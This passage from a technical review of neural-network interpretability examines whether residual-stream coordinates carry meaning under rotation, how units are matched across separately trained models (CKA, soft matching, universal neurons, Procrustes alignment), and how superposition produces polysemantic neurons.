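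This explains why whole prototypes work so well. Suppose that, after we subtract the vocabulary's average from every vector, an animal token lies 70 degrees from the average animal, a rather loose fit. In a random basis, its signs would match the average animal's on about 61 percent of coordinates, compared with 50 percent for a token at right angles. Chance variation over 2,560 coordinates is about one percentage point, so counting matching signs separates the two tokens almost perfectly. Real prototypes use fewer coordinates, which adds noise, but they keep the ones that agree most. A high AUC shows that tokens for the same concept cluster together, which they would do in any basis. The nearest-match results for images and sound have the same explanation.

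Prediction from signs alone doesn't need special axes either. After a random rotation, a vector's coordinates look like Gaussian draws, and the vector of their signs has a cosine of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with the original. Discarding the magnitudes therefore keeps most of the direction, and the final matrix can still be used to predict from it. As a control, Nalagatla shuffled the signs among the coordinates, which reduced accuracy to zero, but shuffling would destroy the direction in any basis.

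Nalagatla also trained linear probes and says they converge to "axis-aligned" weights, because 99.9 percent of the weights examined had the same sign as the prototype. Any probe that points from the average token towards the average animal will have positive weights on the coordinates where animals tend to have more positive values, so the signs should also agree after a rotation. An axis-aligned probe in the usual sense would put nearly all its weight on a few coordinates.

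The signs of two coordinates also share less than 0.006 bits of information on average. Random mixtures of many features are nearly uncorrelated in pairs too, so this result does not establish that coordinates are independent channels, though Nalagatla takes it as evidence that they are. For Gaussian coordinates, 0.005 bits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. Random axes would typically be that weakly correlated if the activations varied evenly over about 60 directions. The lowest averages in the paper, near 0.0004 bits, would require about 700 directions.

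The sign-flipping experiment shows that the pattern matters to the model's output. But reversing hundreds of matching signs also reverses much of the vector's component along the concept, which should work in a rotated basis too. Flipping had no effect until it covered more than about 200 to 500 coordinates. Features that Nalagatla found without labels involved about 900 of Qwen's 2,560 coordinates on average. These numbers fit a concept represented by a direction that spans many coordinates better than coordinates with meanings of their own.

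The later version in effect tests sign counting in an arbitrary basis. Nalagatla and colleagues rebuilt the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* in the version without a hidden nonlinearity, so the architecture gives the axes no meaning. Sign counting still detected 88 to 100 percent of the features that the network represented, the same as projecting onto each feature's own direction in all five configurations.

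### The missing rotated control

Neither version repeats its measurements after a random rotation. The controls for concept detection use random sets of example tokens and untrained networks. Random tokens don't cluster by meaning, and an untrained network's activations show little such clustering, so a trained model would pass both controls in any basis.

The best single coordinates average 0.77 to 0.84, which could reflect special axes or just a search through thousands of candidates. The formula for whole vectors does not settle which. A coordinate that is positive for half the vocabulary cannot score above 0.75, even if it has the same sign for every example token. Random axes could come close to that limit. If the animal tokens lie 54 degrees from their shared average and the remaining variation is roughly Gaussian, the best of 2,560 random directions would have the same sign for about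 99 percent of these tokens. Scores above 0.75 require a coordinate whose signs are unbalanced across the vocabulary, but random directions can also have this imbalance if all activations share a large component. The result of De Varda and colleagues suggests that a rotation would lower the observed averages slightly.

Outlier coordinates can distort this control. In the stored basis, an outlier determines only one sign, but a rotation spreads it over all the coordinates, which could keep many of their signs the same from token to token. The rotated signs would then look uninformative even if the ordinary stored coordinates had no special meaning. Subtracting each coordinate's average before the rotation would remove most of this effect.

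Nalagatla claims only that the stored basis is good enough for reading features, not that it is unique or optimal, and this claim holds up fairly well. The later version reports an AUC of 0.990 on example tokens held out from building the prototypes, compared with 0.971 for the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to find useful directions in activations. But detecting features with little compute does not support the larger plan of cataloguing what each coordinate encodes, because if the basis is arbitrary, the catalogue would describe one of many equivalent copies of the model.

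### Neurons that write the pattern

The reported link between features and individual neurons has to be assessed separately because it relies on weights as well as activations. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. For each of 1,500 features found without labels, Nalagatla looked for a neuron in the preceding MLP layer whose vector matched more than 70 percent of the feature's signs. Such a neuron existed for 20.1 percent of features in Qwen 3.5-4B, 19.7 percent in Gemma 3-4B and 1.9 percent in Mistral 7B. With random weights, the share was zero.

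These figures are not directly comparable, because the 20 percent figure excludes a neuron's small weights and the control includes them. With all weights included, the trained models' shares fall to 6, 2 and 0.2 percent. Chance is still a poor explanation for the remaining matches. Random signs would agree on average on 50 percent of 900 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so 70 percent agreement is about 12 standard deviations above the mean. Training evidently produces some neurons that write roughly in the direction of a concept.

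That finding can be true even if no residual-stream coordinate has a meaning. Rotating the stream turns the neuron's vector and the concept's direction together, so the angle between them stays the same. The match is therefore evidence about the neuron, whose own axis the nonlinearity privileges, and not about the coordinates it writes to. The evidence about neurons is also mixed. In the two vision transformers, the neurons that fired most selectively for a category wrote its pattern with 50 and 52 percent agreement, compared with 50 percent for random neurons. The later version omits the link and states that these neurons have not been shown to be the causal writers of a concept.

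### Privileged coordinates and privileged directions

A privileged coordinate is a stored axis that the architecture or the training singles out. A privileged direction has a special role in what the model computes and can point anywhere relative to the stored axes, so a model can have directions with clear functions even when its single coordinates mean nothing. For example, if $u$ is the row of the final matrix for the token "Paris" and $h$ is the last residual-stream vector, then $u^\top h$ is the logit for "Paris". Rotating $u$ and $h$ together changes every entry of $u$ but not the logit, for the same reason that it does not change a probe's score. If $u$ has length one and is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each entry has a size of 1/64, and a single coordinate of $h$ gives almost no information about the logit.

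*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses the prediction direction as a reference point. This direction is the row of the final matrix for the token the model currently predicts. Guda first removes each activation's component along it, then splits the rest into three perpendicular parts, D, S and F. D contains the 2 to 12 directions along which activations differ most between prompts, S contains the next few, and F contains the thousands that remain.

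Guda found that geometry and behaviour changed along this sequence in all 18 models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, D had an effective dimension of about 4 on short questions, and this did not depend significantly on the width of the stream. Guda then applied a fixed random rotation within one part, about 70 percent of the way through the network, at every generation step. The text diverged from the original after an average of 1.17 tokens when the rotation was within D, 5.63 within S, and 22.86 within a random set of 12 directions.

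It is less clear that the prediction direction organises any of this. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Guda calls this striking in a summary of the work, but a large angle is the default, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within two degrees of perpendicular. The large angle also means that removing the prediction direction first should hardly change the main axes. D is then close to an ordinary list of the directions with the most variance. Rotating those directions presumably moves the activation further than rotating the others, which could explain the earlier change in the text.

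One comparison does favour the prediction direction. Guda measured how tightly folded the activations are in each part. Ranking directions by variance alone reproduced 80 percent of the trend on the simplest prompts but only 46 percent on the most diverse. Guda acknowledges that the analysis still needs repeating with other reference tokens and that the random directions are not a clean baseline.

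Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July paper from Anthropic, look for directions by their effect on what a model may say later. Their Jacobian lens starts from a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and measures how it alters the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

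$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the final matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U J_\ell$, whose rows each give the direction for one token in the vocabulary. An activation with a large component along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce that token now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

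Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a small number of them, with non-negative weights. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic adds that these patterns affect performance on such tasks although they are smaller than other representations. The size of a representation therefore does not reliably indicate its function here, as was also true of outlier coordinates.

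The paper appeared on Anthropic's own Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, but invited commentary is not peer review.

The lens does not depend on the stored axes. Under a shared rotation, $W_U$ becomes $W_U Q^\top$ and $J_\ell$ becomes $Q J_\ell Q^\top$. If the final normalisation commutes with rotation, the scores stay the same because

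$$(W_U Q^\top)(Q J_\ell Q^\top)(Q h) = W_U J_\ell h .$$

A rotated copy of the model would therefore produce the same list of words. However, computing $J_\ell$ requires enough access to the model to take gradients through its later layers, whereas counting signs requires only recorded activations.

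## Matching units between separately trained networks

Researchers use unit matching to avoid describing the units of every new network from scratch. If a unit in a second network responds to the same inputs as one already described in the first, the same description applies, even if the two units are at different positions in their layers. To find such pairs, researchers run the same inputs through both networks, record the activations and pair units whose activations rise and fall together. This requires no labelled concepts and no access to the networks beyond their activations.

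The search for matching units can succeed only if both networks place their features on the same axes, in whatever order. If one network represents "cat" with a single unit and the other spreads it over hundreds, the cat unit has no match, even though both networks may represent cats equally well.

### Pairing units by correlation

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet from different random weights. The four networks reached 58.7 to 58.8 percent accuracy. For each layer, they computed the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in another across all the validation images.

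They used these correlations to pair units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit its most correlated counterpart, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each unit its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation.

Both procedures chose the same partner for most units in the first layer. Under semi-matching, correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst, so some units had no close counterpart. Average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave much the same pairs.

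Where the procedures disagreed, one-to-one matching often did much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network represents faces with six units and the other with five, the sixth unit is matched to an almost unrelated one. They conclude that networks learn the same small subspaces but not the same basis vectors within them. On that view, unit matching fails within these subspaces because each network divides the same content differently among its units.

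A correlation of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself. Each unit's match is selected from dozens or hundreds of candidates, so even arbitrary axes would produce some moderately good matches. Repeating the matching on rotated activations shows how high those correlations would be.

### Soft matching and gradual rotation

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, ran this control with a measure that also works for layers of different sizes. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two networks, with one row per input and one column per unit. For layers of equal size, the one-to-one matching distance is

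$$d(X,Y) = \min_{P} \|X - YP\|_F ,$$

where $P$ ranges over all reorderings of the units and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A reordering cannot pair three units with six, so soft matching lets a unit divide itself among several partners. After centring each column and scaling it to length one, the corresponding similarity score is

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j .$$

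Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns, so $x_i^\top y_j$ is the correlation between two units. The entries of $P$ are non-negative. Each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of units, so every unit in a layer carries equal weight. If the layers have the same size, $s$ is the average correlation of the best one-to-one pairing.

Semi-matching can mislead when networks differ in size. Suppose networks A and B have three units each and nothing in common, while network C has six units, which are copies of all the units in A and B. Semi-matching gives both A and B a score of 1 against C, which suggests that A and B are alike. Under soft matching, each unit in A has weight 1/3 and each unit in C has weight 1/6, so only half the weight of a unit in A can be matched to its copy. The other half must be matched to units that have no correlation with it, so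 the score between A and C is 0.5.

For the control, Khosla and Williams trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and gradually rotated the activations of one of them, using the same partial rotations $Q^\alpha$ as Network Dissection. The score fell steadily as the activations rotated away from their original coordinates, in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared a ResNet20 with VGG16, a different convolutional architecture, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would not have produced this trend. Khosla and Williams think the likely cause is that nonlinearities such as ReLU act along the coordinate axes.

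This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, who found that convolutional networks from different seeds do not converge on the same neurons, but the two studies compared the matching score with different reference points. Brown and colleagues found that it was lower than a perfect match and usually lower than the score of untrained networks. Khosla and Williams found that it was higher than the score after a rotation. The axes of separately trained convolutional networks therefore agree more than random axes would, but not closely enough for a researcher to copy a list of unit descriptions from one network to another.

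### Measures that ignore rotation

Many measures of similarity avoid the question of axes altogether. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks in 2019, is one of the most widely used, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). For activations whose columns have mean zero, *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines it as

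$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Now replace $X$ with $XQ$. The columns still have mean zero, because each new column is a weighted sum of old ones. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation on either side leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, so

$$\|(XQ)^\top Y\|_F = \|Q^\top X^\top Y\|_F = \|X^\top Y\|_F, \qquad \|(XQ)^\top XQ\|_F = \|Q^\top X^\top X\,Q\|_F = \|X^\top X\|_F .$$

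Every term in the formula keeps its value, and therefore $\text{CKA}(XQ,Y) = \text{CKA}(X,Y)$. Another way to see this is to write the numerator as a sum over pairs of inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 = \sum_{a,b} (x_a \cdot x_b)(y_a \cdot y_b),$$

where $x_a$ is now the whole activation for input $a$. CKA compares which inputs the two networks treat as similar, and rotation does not change dot products between activations.

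CKA makes no assumption about axes, so it can compare residual streams as readily as convolutional layers. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that Kornblith and colleagues could detect the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds with CKA, but not with several other common measures.

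The same property prevents CKA from detecting whether units correspond. If the two units in the layer that measures cat and car vary independently and by the same amount, CKA between the layer and its copy rotated by 45 degrees is exactly 1, but the best one-to-one pairing of units has an average correlation of only 0.71. For 512 such units and a random rotation, CKA is still 1, but the average correlation of the best pairing is about 0.14. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with the first layer of AlexNet, where many filters clearly detect edges. After a random rotation of the filters, hardly any do, yet the two sets are equivalent under CKA.

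CKA also depends on the relative scale of the coordinates. Suppose two models each have 1,279 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one outlier with a standard deviation of 20. If the models agreed only on the outlier and were otherwise unrelated, their CKA would be about 0.99. Centring does not prevent this, because it only removes outliers that have the same value on every input.

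Whether a measure ignores rotation can change a scientific conclusion. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Linear regression, which can mix a network's units freely, ranked all combinations of network and visual pathway similarly. Soft matching found that the networks, which had learned to recognise objects, fit the pathway associated with object recognition better than two others. (The units on the brain side were voxels, small volumes containing many neurons.)

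### Neurons that recur across language models

A transformer's MLP neurons are the natural place to try unit matching, because the nonlinearity privileges their axes. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared models that differed only in their random seeds. They used five seeds of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium (roughly 350 million parameters), and ran supporting experiments on Pythia-160M.

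They recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the others. As a control, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the other models by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and repeated the search. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big),$$

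where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an ordinary neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a rotated one. A neuron whose best partners average 0.8, and whose best rotated partners average 0.2, has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5.

In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26 percent) and higher in GPT2-small (4.16 percent). Larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues leave this open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds.

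These shares depend on a cut-off, and the researchers say there is no principled value for it. The many neurons below the cut-off may still match better than rotated ones do, so the small shares are compatible with an above-chance average like the one in ResNet20. On the other hand, matches were easier to find because several neurons could share a partner, the partner could come from any layer, and the models differed only in their seeds.

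The neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret. Many responded to a particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters each had their own universal neuron. Others tracked whether the previous token contained a comma, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine.

Across tokens, universal neurons' values before the nonlinearity were strongly skewed and heavy-tailed, as one would expect of units that are usually off and occasionally activate strongly. The other neurons usually had a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. (This is the kurtosis of one unit over many inputs, whereas the test for outlier coordinates used the kurtosis of many units on one input.) A random mixture of many features would also look Gaussian, so by this measure most neurons in these models resemble arbitrary directions, despite their privileged axes.

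Some patterns were consistent across seeds even though most individual neurons were not. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens became common about halfway through the layers, and neurons that lower it outnumbered them in the final layers. This analysis used only the weights, not the activations. As with the detectors in AlexNet, the number of neurons of a given kind seems to vary less between networks than the individual neurons do.

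*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which recur across seeds, through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 percent of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Removing them significantly raised the loss, so the models use them. A description of one of these neurons can reasonably carry over to a model trained from another seed, but only a small minority of neurons recur.

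### Rotated residual streams

Unit matching should fail in the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity to fix its axes. Most training runs draw the starting weights from distributions that favour no direction, or nearly so. If the optimiser also treated all directions alike, training would be as likely to produce any rotated copy of a network as the original, and the rotation between networks trained from two seeds would be uniformly random. This argument does not hold for Adam, which favours the axes in which the weights are stored. If Adam aligned features with those axes strongly enough, the residual streams of two models would differ mainly in the order of their coordinates.

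McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May preprint, tested this on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, each with 71 million parameters and a stream of 512 coordinates. (A two-layer model with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, gave similar results.) McCann recorded activations on the same text and fitted the rotation $R$ that best mapped one model's activations onto another's:

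$$R = \arg\min_{O} \|A_2\, O - A_1\|_F ,$$

where $O$ ranges over all orthogonal matrices. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. McCann fitted a separate $R$ at each of seven places in the network and compared it with what a uniformly random rotation would give.

The main comparison is the distance from $R$ to the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. A random rotation would give about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$, because $\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$ for any rotation of $d$ coordinates, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. But a random reordering of the coordinates would be almost as far from the identity, because it leaves only about one coordinate in place. The distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering is therefore more informative.

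| Relation between the two streams | Distance of $R$ from the identity | Distance of $R$ from the nearest reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates in a random order | About 31.97 | 0 |
| Uniformly random rotation | About 32.00 | About 29.6 |
| Pythia-70m, measured | 31.99 | 29.6 |

A distance of 29.6 means that the best one-to-one pairing of coordinates has an average weight of about 0.14 in $R$, which is what chance produces. A perfect match would have a weight of 1. Adam evidently does not align these models' streams enough for their coordinates to correspond in general.

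A few coordinates could still correspond without changing the distance much, because it weights all 512 directions equally. If six coordinates had exact partners in the other model, the distance would fall only to about 29.4. Outlier coordinates are plausible candidates, and a test restricted to them would be more sensitive.

### What one fitted rotation transfers

McCann also tested whether the fitted rotation lets tools made for one model work on another. The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of feature directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

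Without the rotation, a dictionary from one Pythia model had reconstruction scores between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others, with scores below zero from the third layer onward. The rotation, which takes one matrix multiplication per place in the network, restored most of the reconstruction quality without retraining, raising the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Good reconstruction can overstate how many features two models share. In the bracket model, random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so aligning the mean and covariance of the two sets of activations could account for most of the recovery. A stricter test is whether each dictionary feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between firing patterns from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15 to 51 percent of features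 then had correlations above 0.5, depending on the place in the network. Many features evidently carry over only loosely or not at all.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a uniform rotation. When each model had its own dictionary, at least 99 percent of the features at intermediate layers had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, before any rotation was applied. If the streams differ by a random rotation, the dictionaries should too, and in 512 dimensions the best match among several thousand unrelated directions rarely has a cosine above 0.2. McCann infers that the directions a dictionary writes agree while those it reads are rotated, but a rotation of the stream should affect both. Dictionaries that started training from the same random weights and moved little could look alike for that reason alone, so the agreement needs to be explained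 before it can count as evidence of shared features.

McCann also claims in the abstract that the fitted rotation transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. The geometry makes this a reasonable prediction, but the experiments do not test it, because they apply the vectors only without rotation. Three Pythia vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, changed the output of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the model they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure captures only how much the output distribution changes, not whether it changes in the intended direction or the opposite one.

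Stored coordinates are more stable within a single training run. Between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia model, the fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity, so coordinates kept an average weight of about 0.72 on themselves. Even so, a dictionary from the early checkpoint scored −0.86 on the late one before rotation and 0.73 after it. These results come from one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

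### Whether one rotation fits the whole network

If two networks were exact rotated copies of each other, a single rotation would relate them from the embeddings to the output. The separate fits in McCann's study do not test for such a rotation. The bracket models give some evidence against one, since their weights remained far apart even after a search over the known symmetries, including a rotation of the stream.

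In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, an August 2026 preprint, Mark Oskin compared two models of 125 million parameters trained from different seeds. He first aligned the models with a rotation based on their final matrices, which agreed fairly well ($R^2 = 0.81$). He then compared the directions that represented concepts in each model, in the layers before the answer forms. These directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 for random orientations and about 20 for repeated measurements within one model. The rotation that aligned the outputs therefore did not align the concepts.

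The finding comes from one pair of models. If it holds more widely, researchers who want to transfer directions between models have to fit a rotation at the relevant layer and cannot derive it from the output vocabulary.

### Choosing the basis before training

If training does not determine the basis of the stream, an engineer could fix it in advance to make models comparable. Oskin took a step in that direction by training models with a prescribed random basis, and seven of eight seeds trained successfully. In the layers where the penalty applied, the sum of squared correlations between coordinates was 3 to 28 times lower in the prescribed basis than in others. The difference persisted after he removed the five strongest directions, so it did not depend on a few large components. Perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5.

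Oskin argues that models sharing a prescribed basis would be comparable without alignment. His experiment did not test this, because each run drew its own basis. The penalty also requires only that coordinates be uncorrelated, which does not determine which feature each one represents. Two networks could satisfy it and still represent "cat" on different axes. If several coordinates have equal variance, they also remain uncorrelated under any rotation among them.

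The models are small and come from one architecture and one corpus, and four of the study's nine ordinary runs failed to produce a usable model. A direct test would give models from several seeds the same basis, compute their soft matching score, then rotate one model and compute the score again.

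## Transformer MLP neurons and superposition

A transformer's MLP layers apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation and don't have the rotation problem of the residual stream. Many neurons are still hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

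In the 2021 paper that introduced the term "privileged basis", Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect MLP neurons to be readable. The nonlinearity should encourage features to align with the neurons. An MLP layer also has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so more neurons are available per feature. And information can bypass the layer along the residual stream, so the neurons don't have to carry everything that later layers use.

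In practice they had little success. They found it much harder to form hypotheses about these neurons, except for those about 5 percent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They didn't report how many neurons they could interpret, and they left MLP layers out of most of the paper, although these layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In a follow-up note from February 2023, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote that MLP neurons are typically uninterpretable and pointed to other researchers who had found the same.

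A neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws might be detecting something they share that people have not noticed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, accept this possibility but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together. Features might also be misaligned with the neuron axes by chance. Elhage and colleagues favour an explanation based on superposition, which would make some polysemantic neurons unavoidable.

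### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.7, 0.7). Each feature is either absent or fully present. Neuron 1 is active for both A and C, and neuron 2 is active for both B and C. C alone produces the same activation that A and B would produce together if each were at 70 percent strength.

The next layer can still tell the features apart on most inputs. If the two neurons have the values $h_1$ and $h_2$, it can compute

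$$\hat A = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad \hat B = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \qquad \hat C = \text{ReLU}\big(2.5\,(h_1 + h_2 - 1)\big).$$

| Features present | Activation | $\hat A$ | $\hat B$ | $\hat C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The values are correct when only one feature is present and wrong when A and B occur together. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, A and B occur together on one input in 10,000, and some pair of the three occurs together on about three in 10,000. A network that left C out would make an error on one input in 100, so representing all three features produces fewer errors.

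This arrangement makes neuron 1 easy to misread. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, about ten contain A, ten contain C, and probably none contains both. A sets the neuron to 1 and C sets it to only 0.7, so the ten inputs that activate it most would all contain A, and the reader would miss C, which accounts for half of the inputs that activate the neuron. In a sample of a million inputs, about 100 contain both features and set the neuron to 1.7. The top ten would then all contain both, and the neuron would seem to detect the combination of A and C.

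Rotating the layer would not help, because two axes can line up with at most two of the three directions. A suitable rotation could fix a basis that is only arbitrary, but no rotation can give each feature its own unit when there are more features than units. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition*, so a vector there can have both an arbitrary basis and more features than dimensions.

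Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps between features can be much smaller than in this example. The number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### When superposition pays

The toy model described earlier, which compresses a list of features $x$ and reconstructs it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, shows when a network adopts this arrangement. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much errors on it count towards the loss:

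$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the model represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by placing pairs of the less important ones in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest. A smaller model with five features and two dimensions arranged four features in two opposite pairs at 80 percent sparsity, and all five in a pentagon at 90 percent.

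For a version without the ReLU, the loss has roughly two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 ,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first part falls when the model represents a feature at full length. The second part is interference, which grows when two directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. The ReLU changes the balance because it sets negative values to zero. If two features point in opposite directions, one at full strength contributes −1 to the other's output, and the ReLU removes it.

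The smallest case, with two features and one hidden dimension, shows why the change is sudden. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let the features have importance 1 and $I$. A model can drop the second feature and always guess its average, or it can store the two in opposite directions. If we leave out the small gains from tuning the second solution further, the expected losses are

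$$L_{\text{drop}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right), \qquad L_{\text{opposite}} = (1 + I)\,\frac{p^2}{6}.$$

The second formula has only a $p^2$ term because two features stored in opposite directions cause errors only when both are present. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, and the square of that error averages 1/6.

| Probability that a feature is present | Loss if the model drops one | Loss with opposite directions |
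|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

The table assumes that the two features are equally important. In that case, superposition is better than dropping a feature when each feature is active less than 57 percent of the time, and at 1 percent it reduces the loss a hundredfold. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the switch comes at 16 percent. Elhage and colleagues also found such a boundary in trained models. They varied the sparsity and the second feature's relative importance, trained ten models for each combination, discarded the worst and averaged the others. They call the switch a phase change, by analogy with physics, because the best arrangement changes abruptly while sparsity and importance vary smoothly.

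### Superposition with a privileged basis

This model has no privileged basis unless its hidden layer has a ReLU. In a version with a ReLU, five hidden neurons, and ten features, each neuron represented one feature when features were common. The network behaved differently as the features became rarer.

| Share of inputs containing each feature | Arrangement in the best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|
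| At least about 50% | One feature per neuron |
| About 20 to 50% | Three neurons with one feature each, and two neurons shared by three features |
| 15% | Two neurons with one feature each, and three shared by five features |
| 12% | One neuron with one feature, and four shared by six features |
| 5 to 8% | All five neurons shared by eight features |
| 4% or less | A pair of neurons for each feature |

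Readable and polysemantic neurons can therefore exist in the same layer, and here the readable ones represented the most important features. The polysemantic neurons were also far from random mixtures of features. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each of the ten features has its own pair, each feature involves only two neurons and each neuron helps represent four features. After a random rotation, every feature would involve all five neurons.

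The hidden ReLU in this network does no useful computation, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU. They showed that networks can also do this in superposition, but they still call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### Changing the architecture

If the choice of activation function affects how features align with neurons, a different function might align them better. Elhage and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual GELU in the MLP layers with a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

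$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax turns a vector into positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the largest entries. SoLU multiplies each entry by its softmax weight, so large entries suppress small ones, and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over many neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU reduces the first to a length of about 3.8 and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

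People who examined neurons without knowing which type of model they came from could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of neurons in standard models and 60 percent in SoLU models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. Both percentages may be too high, because a quick hypothesis may not survive a wider test. Annotators of BERT also found a pattern in the top sentences for most random directions. The difference between the two model types is more reliable, since the same people applied the same standard to both.

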